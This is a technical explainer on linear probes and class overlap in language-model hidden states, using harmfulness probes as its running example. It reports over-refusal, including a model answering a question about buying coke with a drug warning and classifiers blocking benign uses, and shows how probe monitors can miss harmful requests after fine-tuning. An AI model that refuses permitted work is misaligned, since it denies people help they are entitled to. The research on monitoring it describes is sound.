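# Linear probes and class overlap in the hidden representations of neural networks

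## What hidden states, linear probes and class overlap are

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of a neural network to find out whether that activity differs between two or more kinds of input. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method for image classifiers and compared their probes to thermometers, which take readings in many places without affecting what they measure. Researchers have since used probes on language models to check whether a statement is true, whether a response is deceptive or whether a request is harmful. A few hundred labelled examples are enough to train a probe.

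Inferring how a network will behave from a probe's success requires much more support than inferring what the network represents. Many readers of probe results draw both conclusions from that success alone.

### Layers, token positions and hidden states

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another using weights, which are numbers set during training. The list a layer produces for a given input is a hidden state. A user sees only the network's input and final output, not the lists in between.

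A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer then updates the list at every token position by adding information from earlier positions and the result of a computation on that position alone (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). Each hidden state in a language model is therefore identified by a layer and a token position. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers at each position. For a request of 20 tokens, such a model computes 640 hidden states, or about 2.6 million numbers, before it produces the first word of its answer.

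The position matters a lot because a hidden state depends only on the input up to and including its position. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" (which asks how to stop a running program written in the Python language) and "How can I kill a person?" have identical hidden states at the word "kill" in every layer, because the words up to that point are the same. Only the hidden state at the last position can reflect the whole input, so researchers usually use hidden states from near the end of the prompt.

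In a chat model, "the end" of the prompt can mean either the last token of the user's request or the last token of the chat template, the short run of fixed marker tokens that the software adds after the request to hand the turn to the model. The model computes the first token of its answer at the second position. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, probed hidden states at both positions and got different results, so a probe result is hard to interpret unless the position is stated.

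### Class clouds and borderline inputs

A list of 4,096 numbers fixes a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, just as three numbers fix a point in a room. Distances, averages and straight lines work much the same way in both spaces. Once a researcher chooses a layer and a position, each request becomes one point. A class is a group of inputs that share a label, and its points form a cloud. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, draws safe and unsafe prompts as two clouds in a 4,096-dimensional space, with an arrow from the centre of one to the centre of the other.

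Three groups of requests to a chat model will serve as the running example:

- harmful requests, such as "How can I kill a person?"
- plainly harmless requests, such as "Give three tips for staying healthy"
- harmless requests that sound risky, such as "How can I kill a Python process?"

The pairing of the person with the Python process comes from Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*. To test whether models refuse clearly safe requests, they wrote 250 safe prompts that use the vocabulary of unsafe ones in contexts such as double meanings, figures of speech and video games. They also wrote 200 unsafe counterparts, changing the wording as little as possible. For example, when asked where to buy a can of coke, an early Llama 2 chat model from Meta replied with a warning about illegal drugs.

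Röttger and colleagues called this exaggerated safety. The more common name now is over-refusal, meaning a language model's refusal of a harmless request that looks risky. *OR-Bench* (2024) extended the testing to 80,000 prompts. Some current models now rarely make the coke mistake. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported very low over-refusal for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on requests touching its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. The problem persists in the separate classifiers that companies run alongside their models. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin in cybersecurity and accepted that its classifiers would still block "some benign or borderline uses".

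A borderline input is one whose class is ambiguous, or one that resembles the other class closely enough for the network to get it wrong. The Python question is borderline because it resembles the other class, though its own class is clear to a human reader. A question about which household cleaners give off poisonous gas when mixed is ambiguous, since a careful parent and a poisoner could both ask it in the same words.

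A "borderline" request doesn't necessarily have a hidden state near the border between classes. The hidden state of the Python question might lie deep among those of harmless requests, in which case only its wording is borderline, or it might lie among those of harmful requests. In at least some models, this position seems related to mistakes. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to harmless phrases that happened to accompany harmful requests in safety training, and reports that models refused harmless queries more often when the queries' hidden states were closer to those of such phrases.

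### The linear probe as a flat cut

To build a probe for harmfulness, a researcher collects requests labelled harmful or harmless, runs them through the network and records the hidden state of each at one layer and one position. A standard fitting procedure then looks for the hyperplane that best separates the hidden states of harmful requests from those of harmless ones. A hyperplane divides a space with thousands of dimensions in two, as a straight line divides a page or a flat sheet divides a room. Fitting the probe does not change the network's weights or its answers.

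For a new request, the probe returns a score that depends only on which side of the cut the hidden state falls and how far from the cut it lies. Moving the hidden state parallel to the cut does not change the score. The probe therefore reduces 4,096 numbers to one, measured along a single direction fitted to the labels.

A probe is easily confused with the network's own linear classifier, the output layer. The output layer turns the final hidden state into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and these scores are converted into probabilities for the next token. Both compute weighted sums, but the output layer is trained with the rest of the network, and its scores determine what the model writes. Researchers build a probe separately, usually after the network has been trained. They can apply it at any layer, and its score doesn't affect the model's output.

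The labels also differ. A chat model outputs only next words, some of which begin a refusal, and has no output marked "harmful". In the prompts that Tsatsos used, "unsafe" means that a well-calibrated model should refuse. The label therefore describes the prompt, and a probe can predict it perfectly even from the hidden states of a model that never refuses.

### Held-out data and AUROC

A cut in thousands of dimensions has thousands of adjustable numbers, often more than there are labelled requests to fit it on. The procedure can therefore find a cut that fits the quirks of those requests, and success on them then proves little. For this reason, researchers set some requests aside before fitting and score the probe only on these held-out requests. Cao and colleagues had 720 harmful and 720 harmless requests. They fitted their probes on 432 of each and computed every reported number on the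 remaining 288 of each.

Testing a probe on held-out requests guards against memorising but does less against shortcuts. If the harmful requests all came from one collection and the harmless ones from another, the held-out requests would share the same differences in phrasing, and the probe could use those to tell them apart. Tsatsos used a stricter test on the XSTest prompts, holding out whole types of prompt together with their unsafe counterparts, so that the probe was always tested on a kind of request it had not been fitted on.

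The usual measure of a probe's success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which some papers call AUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, three harmful requests might score 5, 3 and 1, and three harmless ones 2, 0 and −1. The harmful request scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 1 against 2, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

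AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be computed without choosing a threshold between "flag" and "let pass". It therefore doesn't show whether a particular threshold works. If we subtract 10 from all six scores, the AUROC is still 0.89, but an alarm set to go off above zero, which used to catch all three harmful requests, now catches none. AUROC also doesn't measure how far apart the two groups are. It is 1 whenever every harmful request scores higher than every harmless one, however small the gap.

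### Three questions about the same hidden states

Reports on probes often slide between three questions:

1. Do the hidden states contain enough to tell the classes apart?
2. How far do the class clouds overlap?
3. What does the network do with the difference?

A linear probe tests only whether a flat boundary can separate the classes. A good score on held-out data shows that a simple classifier can extract the information from the hidden states. Networks can also carry much information that they don't need, as Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed in *What do your logits know?*. They gave models that accept images a picture and a yes-or-no question about one object in it. Probes on the hidden states could recover nearly everything they tested about the scene, including the colours of background objects, which the question never mentioned and the correct one-word answer didn't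 require. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this kind of case to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but it would be odd to say that the pond represents the word.

Overlap concerns the shape and spacing of the clouds, and its value depends on how it is measured. Two large sheets of paper stacked with a sliver of air between them have nearly the same centre, and the gap is tiny compared with their width. A measure that compares the distance between centres with the overall spread would therefore show nearly total overlap, yet a flat cut through the gap separates the sheets perfectly. High probe accuracy is thus compatible with clouds that mostly overlap by such a measure, a point that *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò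 and Klindt, 2026) develops for image models. Conversely, a marble inside a hollow ball shares no space with the ball, but no flat cut can separate them.

Finding out what the network does with the difference requires evidence about the network's behaviour, which the probe doesn't provide. For a chat model, this means collecting and sorting its answers. Cao and colleagues had two other language models label each answer as a refusal, a deflection, compliance or incoherent text. To learn whether the difference *causes* the refusals, researchers also have to alter the hidden states or the network itself.

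Whether the classes are distinguishable, how far apart they are and how the model behaves need not change together, even for a single request. Cao and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for instructions on robbing a bank, and it refused. After they trained it briefly on ordinary, harmless instructions, it began planning the robbery. A probe fitted on the original model still scored the request as harmful at the request's last token. At the chat template's last token, the request's score had moved about halfway from the harmful average to the harmless one. The classes therefore remained distinguishable, and the distance shrank at the template's last token but held at the request's.

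The same split can appear in over-refusal, when a model refuses a harmless request. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined the hidden states of such requests. They tended to lie closer to those of other harmless requests at the last token of the request, but closer to those of refused requests at the end of the template. A researcher who examined only the hidden states at the request's last token would have no warning of the wrongful refusal.

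When a model starts complying with harmful requests, its hidden states may have stopped distinguishing them from harmless ones. It is also possible that the hidden states distinguish them as well as ever, but whatever turns that distinction into a refusal has weakened. The refusal rate is the same in both cases, but anyone using probes to explain the model needs to know which one applies, because that determines whether to restore the distinction or its effect on refusal.

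An operator who uses a probe to flag harmful requests to a chat model has to choose a threshold, and that choice matters most for borderline inputs. Tsatsos trained probes on the XSTest prompts and tested them on OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign. The probes flagged between 29% and 42% of these prompts, and he concluded that they partly detect whether a prompt sounds harmful. He did not measure refusals, so these are the probes' false positive rates and don't show whether the models would have answered.

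## How a linear probe is trained and how overlap is measured

Anyone who trains a probe has to choose a layer, a token position, a set of examples and a fitting method. Each choice affects how much the classes appear to overlap.

### Choosing the layer, the position and the examples

The direction that separates two classes changes as an input passes through a network's layers. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) measures this change for 17 concepts in 29 language models. In each layer, it defines the direction as the line from the mean hidden state of texts that express a concept to the mean of texts that do not. It compares directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. Between the start and end of a stretch of layers in which the classes become more separated, the average cosine was 0.285, an angle of about 73 degrees. Estimation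 noise alone would have left it near 0.97. A direction fitted in one layer can therefore be far from the correct one a few layers later, so researchers fit a separate probe for each layer they test.

The best layer to probe is less clear. Henry's probes did better just after such a stretch than at the layer of greatest separation in 69% of 493 comparisons. But they did better there than at control layers of similar depth only 53% of the time, which is no better than chance. The gain seems to come from probing later in the network, not from any special layer.

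Researchers either probe a single token position or average over several. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) used probes to test whether models can tell correct medical answers from wrong ones. They ended every item with the same yes-or-no question and probed its last token, so the wording at that position never varied.

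Most teams fit a probe in every layer, or every second one, and compare the scores. The highest of many scores is partly luck, so choosing the layer on the test data inflates the result. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured this effect in networks trained on brain recordings. Choosing the layer on separate validation data instead lowered the best score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer had seemed better than the network's output only because the layer was chosen on the test data.

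The remedy is to choose the layer and other settings on a third group of examples, separate from those used for fitting and testing. Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, chose one layer per probe on validation questions and kept it for every test set. Mishra and colleagues instead reported the best layer's score on each test set. This probably raised their scores, but likely only a little, since a median of eight layers scored within the margin of error of the best. Cao and colleagues avoided the choice by reporting the median score over all layers between 50% and 95% of the network's depth.

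Related examples, such as the matched prompts in XSTest, also have to stay on the same side of a split. Each medical fact in Mishra and colleagues' data appears once with the right answer and once with a wrong one, and they kept the two versions together.

The number of examples affects the choice of fitting method, and it varies widely between studies. Cao and colleagues fitted each probe on 864 requests and Mishra and colleagues on 800 statements, while Bhandari and colleagues had between 643,000 and 1.2 million examples.

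### Standardising and fitting by logistic regression

The numbers in a hidden state differ in scale. One coordinate might range over hundreds and another over hundredths. Researchers therefore usually standardise: they subtract each coordinate's mean and divide by its standard deviation,

zⱼ = (hⱼ − mⱼ) / sⱼ

where hⱼ is the j-th number in the hidden state. The means and standard deviations have to come from the training data only, as in *Excess Separability* (2026), or information about the test examples leaks into the probe. They are also part of the probe. When Cao and colleagues applied a probe to a fine-tuned model, they kept the original model's means and standard deviations. Had they recomputed them, a shift of all the hidden states together would have disappeared from the result.

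The most common fitting method is logistic regression. The probe has one weight per coordinate, collected in a list w, and a constant b. Its score for an input is

s = w·z + b

which means multiplying each coordinate by its weight, adding up the products and adding b. The function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns this score into a probability that the request is harmful. If y is +1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, the fitting procedure looks for the w and b that minimise

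loss = average of log(1 + e^(−y·s)) + λ‖w‖²

The first term is small when the score has the right sign and is far from zero. For a harmful request it is 0.05 at a score of 3, 0.69 at a score of 0 and 3.05 at a score of −3, so confident mistakes increase the loss the most. The second term is the L2 penalty, the sum of the squared weights multiplied by a strength λ.

Without the penalty, the loss has no minimum when a hyperplane separates the training classes perfectly, which is usual with so many coordinates. Scaling up all the weights of such a hyperplane always lowers the loss further, so the weights grow without limit during training. The penalty stops this growth and also reduces memorisation of the training data.

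Papers often report the penalty as C, following the software package scikit-learn, where a smaller C means a stronger penalty. With n training examples, λ = 1/(2nC). Cao and colleagues used C = 0.05, which gives a λ of about 0.012. Mishra and colleagues used C = 1, which by the same formula makes their penalty nearly twenty times weaker. Choosing the strength on validation data is better than fixing it in advance. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) tried C = 0.01, 0.1 and 1 together with different layers and ways of combining tokens. The strongest penalty, C = 0.01, worked best for all five models, so an even stronger one might have worked better.

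Unequal class sizes need a correction too, because a probe fitted on 900 harmless and 100 harmful requests can reach 90% accuracy by labelling every request harmless. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, weighted each example by the total number of examples divided by twice the size of its class. With 900 harmless and 100 harmful requests, each harmful request would have a weight of 5 and each harmless one a weight of 0.56, so both classes would carry equal total weight. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) found that weighting the loss worked better than sampling the rarer class more often.

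### Three other ways to find a direction

The simplest alternative is the difference-of-means probe. Its direction is the line joining the two class means,

w = μ₁ − μ₀

where μ₁ is the mean hidden state of harmful requests and μ₀ that of harmless ones. The boundary crosses this line at right angles, halfway between the means. There is no penalty to choose and no search. Standardising does change the direction, however, because it shrinks coordinates with a large spread. Bhandari and colleagues computed the difference on raw hidden states and Cao and colleagues on standardised ones, so the two teams' "difference of means" are not quite the same probe.

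The difference of means takes no account of how the hidden states spread *within* each class. The statistician Ronald Fisher proposed a direction in 1936 that does:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, whose entries measure how much each pair of coordinates varies together among requests of the same class. Multiplying by its inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives less weight to directions in which requests of the same class vary widely. This kind of probe is also called linear discriminant analysis (LDA).

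Fisher's direction gives the largest possible gap between the class means relative to the spread around them. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) includes a short proof. The proof stretches and squeezes the space until the within-class cloud is round. A round cloud has the same spread in every direction, so the best direction is the line between the means. Undoing the stretch turns that line into Fisher's direction.

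Σ is hard to estimate. For 4,096 coordinates it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and an estimate from 864 requests has no inverse. The usual solution is shrinkage, which blends the estimated matrix with one that treats all coordinates as independent and equally spread. The resulting direction ranges from Fisher's direction with no blending to the difference of means with complete blending.

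The maximum-margin separator starts from the boundary instead of the means. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines it, this is the cut that keeps the training examples farthest from the boundary while classifying all of them correctly. In symbols, it maximises the smallest value of

y(w·h + b) / ‖w‖

over the training examples. This quantity is an example's distance from the boundary, counted as negative on the wrong side. Only the examples nearest the boundary determine the answer, and moving any of the others a little changes nothing.

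Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that if the classes are separable and there is no penalty, the direction of a logistic probe converges to the maximum-margin direction as training continues. The convergence is very slow and goes on long after the probe has stopped making training errors, so two researchers who run the same unpenalised fit for different lengths of time can end up with different directions.

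### Separation along a probe's direction

Once a probe has reduced each hidden state to a score, its separation of the classes is a question about two sets of numbers. The measure d' (pronounced "d-prime") is the difference between the two mean scores divided by their pooled standard deviation:

d' = (m₁ − m₀) / √((σ₁² + σ₀²)/2)

where m₁ and m₀ are the classes' mean scores and σ₁² and σ₀² their variances. A d' of 2 means that the class means are two typical spreads apart. Multiplying all scores by ten changes nothing. Because d' uses only means and variances, it is the same whether the classes mix at the edges or a few extreme scores have inflated the spread.

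The overlap coefficient measures the mixing more directly. The distribution of scores for each class can be drawn as a curve with an area of 1 under it. The coefficient is the area under both curves, so it is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they don't overlap. A researcher has to estimate both curves from a limited number of scores, and the result depends on how much smoothing the researcher applies.

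If both sets of scores follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with the same variance, d' determines everything else. Write Φ(x) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Then:

- accuracy = Φ(d'/2)
- AUROC = Φ(d'/√2)
- overlap = 2Φ(−d'/2)

In the accuracy formula, the threshold is halfway between the means, so each mean lies d'/2 standard deviations from it and a fraction Φ(d'/2) of each class falls on the correct side. The two density curves also cross at the threshold, so their shared area consists of the two tails beyond it, each of size Φ(−d'/2). AUROC is the probability that a random score from the class with the higher mean exceeds a random score from the other class. Measured in units of the common standard deviation, the difference between the two scores has mean d' and variance 2, so it is positive with probability Φ(d'/√2).

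| d' | Accuracy | AUROC | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.760 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.921 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.983 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.998 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 99.997% | 1.000 | under 0.0001 |

AUROC is almost useless for tracking changes in d' at the bottom of this table. Halving d' from 8 to 4 lowers AUROC only from 1.000 to 0.998, a difference that would be lost in the rounding most papers use.

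Cao and colleagues found this pattern in fine-tuned models that had begun to comply with many more harmful requests. At the chat template's last token, the d' of their original probes fell to a median of 38% of its former value, but AUROC never dropped below 0.981. By the formulas, a fall in d' from 7.9 to 3.0, which is also a fall to 38%, lowers AUROC only from 1.000 to 0.983. The d' fell because the gap between the mean scores shrank to about half and the spread of the scores grew by a factor of 1.3. An operator who kept the old threshold would have missed a median of 39% of the harmful requests.

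### The same clouds along two directions

A two-dimensional example shows how much the measured overlap depends on the probe. Suppose each hidden state has two coordinates, x and y, and the hidden states in each class follow a Gaussian distribution. The difference between the class means is (2, 0). Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8.

The difference-of-means probe uses x alone. Its mean score differs by 2 between the two classes, and the standard deviation within each class is 1, so d' = 2. Accuracy is 84% and the overlap is 0.32.

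Fisher's direction is (1, −0.8), up to a constant factor, so the probe's score is x − 0.8y. The means still differ by 2, because y has the same mean in both classes, but the variance is now 1 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. The standard deviation falls to 0.6 and d' rises to 2/0.6 = 3.33. Accuracy is 95% and the overlap is 0.10.

y helps even though it doesn't predict the class on its own. Suppose that x rises with both the harmfulness and the length of a request, while y rises only with length. A high x could then come from a harmful request or just a long one. Subtracting most of y from x removes the effect of length and leaves a cleaner measure of harmfulness.

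Both calculations used the same network and hidden states. For Gaussian clouds with the same covariance, the overlap along Fisher's direction equals the overlap of the full clouds, and no other direction can give less. Of the 0.32 overlap along the difference-of-means probe's direction, 0.10 is therefore due to the hidden states and 0.22 to the choice of direction. A better probe can remove the 0.22, but reducing the 0.10 requires different hidden states, from another layer or a retrained network.

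Cao and colleagues' fine-tuned models showed a similar effect. The 38% figure came from a frozen probe, which they fitted on the original model and applied unchanged to the fine-tuned ones. With a refit probe, trained on each fine-tuned model's own hidden states, 67% of the original separation remained, so nearly half of the apparent loss came from using an outdated direction.

### Measures of whole clouds

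Some measures compare the classes' point clouds directly, without a probe. They can miss a separation that a good probe would find, as with the two stacked sheets of paper, because they use every coordinate or distance, including those unrelated to the classes.

The Fisher ratio is the squared distance between the class means divided by the within-class variance. Along a single direction, it equals d'²/2 if the variances of both classes are added in the denominator, so it gives no information beyond d'. For whole clouds, researchers usually add up the variances of all coordinates. Henry's separation score is the square root of a ratio of this kind. In the two-dimensional example, the score is 1.41 and would stay the same if x and y were uncorrelated, but the accuracy of the best linear probe would fall from 95% to 84% because there would be no shared variation to subtract.

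Papers also define the ratio differently. Sahoo and colleagues compared toxic and harmless comments in two Qwen models and reported ratios of 4.23 and 3.12. Their formula sums the squared differences between the class means over all coordinates but averages the variances, so the ratio grows with the number of coordinates. The two models had 896 and 1,024 coordinates, which makes their raw ratios hard to compare.

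The silhouette score works with distances between individual points. For each point, let a be its average distance to the other points of its class and b its average distance to the points of the other class. Its silhouette is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score for the whole dataset is the average. It ranges from −1 to 1, with values near 1 for tight clusters that are far apart. In high dimensions it can be close to zero even for classes that a probe separates almost perfectly. Take 1,000 independent coordinates with variance 1 and let the class means differ by 6 in just one of them. A probe on that coordinate is 99.9% accurate. Two points of the same class are typically about 44.7 apart and two points of different classes about 45.1, so the silhouette is only about 0.009. The 999 irrelevant coordinates supply nearly all of the distance.

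Sahoo and colleagues use "class overlap" to mean the share of points that are nearer the wrong class mean. This share equals the error rate of the difference-of-means probe, because that probe's boundary consists of the points equally far from both means. It can overstate how much the classes overlap. In the two-dimensional example it is 16%, although Fisher's probe gets only 5% of the points wrong.

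Sahoo and colleagues found that 12.3% of points were closer to the wrong class's mean in a base model, with a silhouette score of 0.245, compared with 18.7% and 0.198 in an instruction-tuned model. They concluded that instruction tuning makes toxic content harder to separate. But the base model had 0.6 billion parameters and the instruction-tuned one had 4 billion, so the difference could come from the training, the size, or both. Researchers also use other measures of whole clouds of points, such as the generalized discrimination value and a topological measure, mainly to compare layers.

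### Which probe to use

Fisher's direction does well when there is plenty of training data from the population on which the probe will be used. Bhandari and colleagues had at least 280 examples per coordinate. They appended the word "True" or "False" to a model's own answer and trained probes to detect whether the word fitted the answer. For Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, the validation AUROC was 0.657 for the difference of means, 0.728 for logistic regression and 0.767 for Fisher's direction. Shrinkage changed almost nothing, as expected when the covariance estimate is already good.

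Logistic regression doesn't assume that the classes have equal covariances or require estimating millions of them. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports average AUROCs of 0.834 for the raw difference of means, 0.920 for Fisher's direction with shrinkage and 0.952 for logistic regression with an L2 penalty. Accounting for the spread within classes, as Fisher's direction does, thus closes most of the gap between the difference of means and logistic regression. On Mishra and colleagues' medical questions, however, the difference of means matched logistic regression, which suggests that correlated spread did little harm along that direction.

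The difference of means is preferable when the direction has to be stable. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) fitted each kind of probe on separate halves of the same data and compared the resulting directions. For English text in one model, the directions from the two halves agreed at 0.858 for the difference of means and 0.516 for logistic weights, where 1 is perfect agreement. For Yoruba text in the same model, the figures were 0.105 and −0.016, so neither method found a stable direction.

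The difference-of-means probe also seems to generalize better to new kinds of data. Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, trained probes on six collections of safe and unsafe prompts and tested them on a seventh, for nine language models. They used a measure of separation similar to d'. On the training collections, logistic probes reached 2.7 and difference-of-means probes 1.0. On the unseen collection, logistic probes kept on average 43% of their separation, while the separation of difference-of-means probes rose slightly. Some of the logistic probes' drop must be overfitting, since the 2.7 was measured on the prompts used to fit them. But on the three hardest unseen collections, their separation was also lower than that of the difference-of-means probes, at 0.85 against 0.95.

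I would not treat this as a general rule. When Bhandari and colleagues moved their probes to PopQA, a set of questions about obscure subjects, the difference of means was their best probe for one model, at 0.672 against 0.595 for Fisher's direction. For Gemma-2-2b-it, the difference of means did no better than chance on the same questions.

The maximum-margin separator suits cleanly separable classes with reliable labels, since it leaves the widest gap between the boundary and the nearest examples. But because the boundary depends on those examples, one harmless request mislabeled "harmful" can shift it sharply or make perfect separation impossible. The same request would move a mean over 432 requests by less than 0.25% of the distance between the request and that mean. The separator is therefore a risky choice for studying borderline inputs, which often have doubtful labels.

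Penalised logistic regression is a sensible default for a monitor that will be used on data similar to its training data. Fitting a difference-of-means probe as well takes almost no extra computation, and a large disagreement between the two probes on new data is a useful warning.

### Comparing probes that point in different directions

Probes that perform about equally well can have very different weights. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B conflicting instructions from a developer and a user, and trained probes to predict whose instructions the model would follow. A Fisher-type probe reached 97% accuracy and a logistic probe 92%, each at its best layer, yet the average cosine between their weight vectors was only 0.296. A difference-of-means probe reached 81% and had a cosine of 0.022 with the Fisher-type probe, hardly more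 than two random directions would have in 4,096 dimensions.

There are two main reasons for this. First, correlated coordinates carry nearly the same information, so one probe may put its weight on x and another on a near copy of x. Second, a coordinate that hardly varies can have a large weight with little effect on the scores. For example, the difference-of-means probe from the two-dimensional example scores requests by x. We can add a coordinate v that has a standard deviation of 0.01, the same mean in both classes and no correlation with x, and then compare this probe with one that scores requests by x + 10v. The cosine between their weights is 0.10, so the directions are almost at right angles. But 10v changes the scores so little that d' only falls from 2 to 1.99, and the two probes rank nearly all requests the same way.

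Mahalanobis cosine similarity corrects for this by weighting directions according to how much the data varies along them. For two probe directions u and v it is

MCS(u, v) = uᵀΣₜₒₜv / √(uᵀΣₜₒₜu × vᵀΣₜₒₜv)

where Σₜₒₜ is the covariance matrix of all the test data, with both classes together. This is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data. For the scores x and x + 10v it is 0.998. For the difference-of-means and Fisher probes of the two-dimensional example, whose scores really do differ, it is 0.82.

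*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), an earlier paper by Ying and others, applied the measure to probes for truthfulness. The paper took probes trained on one dataset and tested them on another. A probe's AUROC on the second dataset was almost a linear function of its Mahalanobis cosine with a probe trained on that dataset. The linear fit accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC, against 56% for the ordinary cosine. Ying and colleagues then extended the test to 24 datasets and three language models. The Mahalanobis cosine accounted for at least 93% of the variation in every condition, and the ordinary cosine for between 6% and 72%.

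They also explain why the relation is so nearly straight. If the second probe points along Fisher's direction and separates its classes very well, the Mahalanobis cosine is approximately

d' / √(4 + d'²)

where d' is the first probe's separation on the new data. AUROC is Φ(d'/√2). Both curves rise steeply at first and then flatten in much the same way, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a line.

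When Ying and colleagues used a difference-of-means probe as the reference, the line accounted for only 79% of the variation. In simulations, it also fitted worse when the classes were very unequal in size or hard to separate. They report a best possible d' above 20 for every real dataset, which would mean practically no overlap. However, they computed those values on the same data they used to estimate the covariance, and for the largest model there were fewer examples than coordinates, which inflates such estimates.

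Computing the measure this way also requires labelled examples from the new dataset, which could be used to test the probe directly. The measure is mainly useful for judging whether two probes are really different. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five kinds of probe by ordinary cosine and takes values well below 1 to mean "genuinely different directions". The directions do differ, but the probes may still give almost the same scores. For example, when Tsatsos reused base models' probes for harmful requests on the successor models, the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by up to 35 degrees, but the old probes' AUROC was still similar.

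## What mathematics says about linear separation

Some probe results follow from mathematics alone, whatever network is being studied. With enough coordinates, a hyperplane can fit any labels. If the class means coincide, logistic regression cannot distinguish the classes, however much they differ in other ways.

### How many labellings a hyperplane can separate

Suppose we scatter N points in d dimensions and label each one harmful or harmless by tossing a coin. Cover's *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities* (1965) calculates the probability that a hyperplane can separate the two classes. This probability depends only on N and d, provided the points are in general position, meaning they have no special alignments. In a plane, for example, no three points may lie on one line.

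Of the 2ᴺ possible labellings, a hyperplane can separate exactly

2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d)]

where (n choose k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of n. For four points in a plane, this gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are the labellings in which diagonally opposite corners share a label.

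The proof, which Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, sets out in a page, adds one point at a time. Take a labelling of the existing points that a hyperplane can separate. If one of the separating hyperplanes passes through the new point, a tiny shift puts that point on either side, so the labelling can be extended in two ways. Otherwise only one extension works. Forcing the hyperplane through the new point costs one dimension, so if C(N, d) is the number of separable labellings,

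C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1)

and applying this rule repeatedly produces the sum above.

Dividing the sum by 2ᴺ gives the separable fraction, which equals the chance that N−1 tosses of a fair coin produce at most d heads. With d+1 points or fewer, there are at most d tosses, so the chance is 1 and a hyperplane can separate every labelling. With 2(d+1) points, there are 2d+1 tosses, so exactly one of heads and tails comes up at most d times. Each is equally likely to be that one, so the fraction is one half.

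The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) shows that in high dimensions, the fraction of labellings a hyperplane can separate drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 within a narrow range around 2(d+1) points. In 4,096 dimensions, the fraction is one half at 8,194 points. With 5% fewer points it is above 99.999%, and with 5% more it is below 0.001%.

### Why 864 prompts in 4,096 dimensions always separate

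Cao and colleagues fitted each probe on 864 requests, each represented by a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. If the hidden states are in general position, a hyperplane can separate the requests under any of the roughly 10²⁶⁰ possible labellings. A probe that scores each request at exactly its label, +1 or −1, must satisfy 864 equations and has 4,097 adjustable numbers (the weights and the constant), so a solution always exists.

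Perfect training accuracy is therefore no evidence that the hidden states represent harmfulness. A probe could also fit shuffled labels perfectly, which researchers use as a control. Such a probe has an expected AUROC of 0.5 on held-out requests, so only held-out performance is informative here. An L2 penalty can leave a few training errors even though some hyperplane separates the training classes perfectly.

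Cover also considered new points, calling one ambiguous if some of the hyperplanes that separate the training classes put it on one side and some on the other. After 864 requests in 4,096 dimensions, every new request in general position is ambiguous, because a hyperplane can still separate all 865 points however they are labelled. For random labels in high dimensions, nearly all new points stay ambiguous until the number of training points, N, passes about twice the number of dimensions, d. At N = 4d, a third of new points are ambiguous. At 280 examples per coordinate, the least that Bhandari and colleagues had, about 0.4% are ambiguous.

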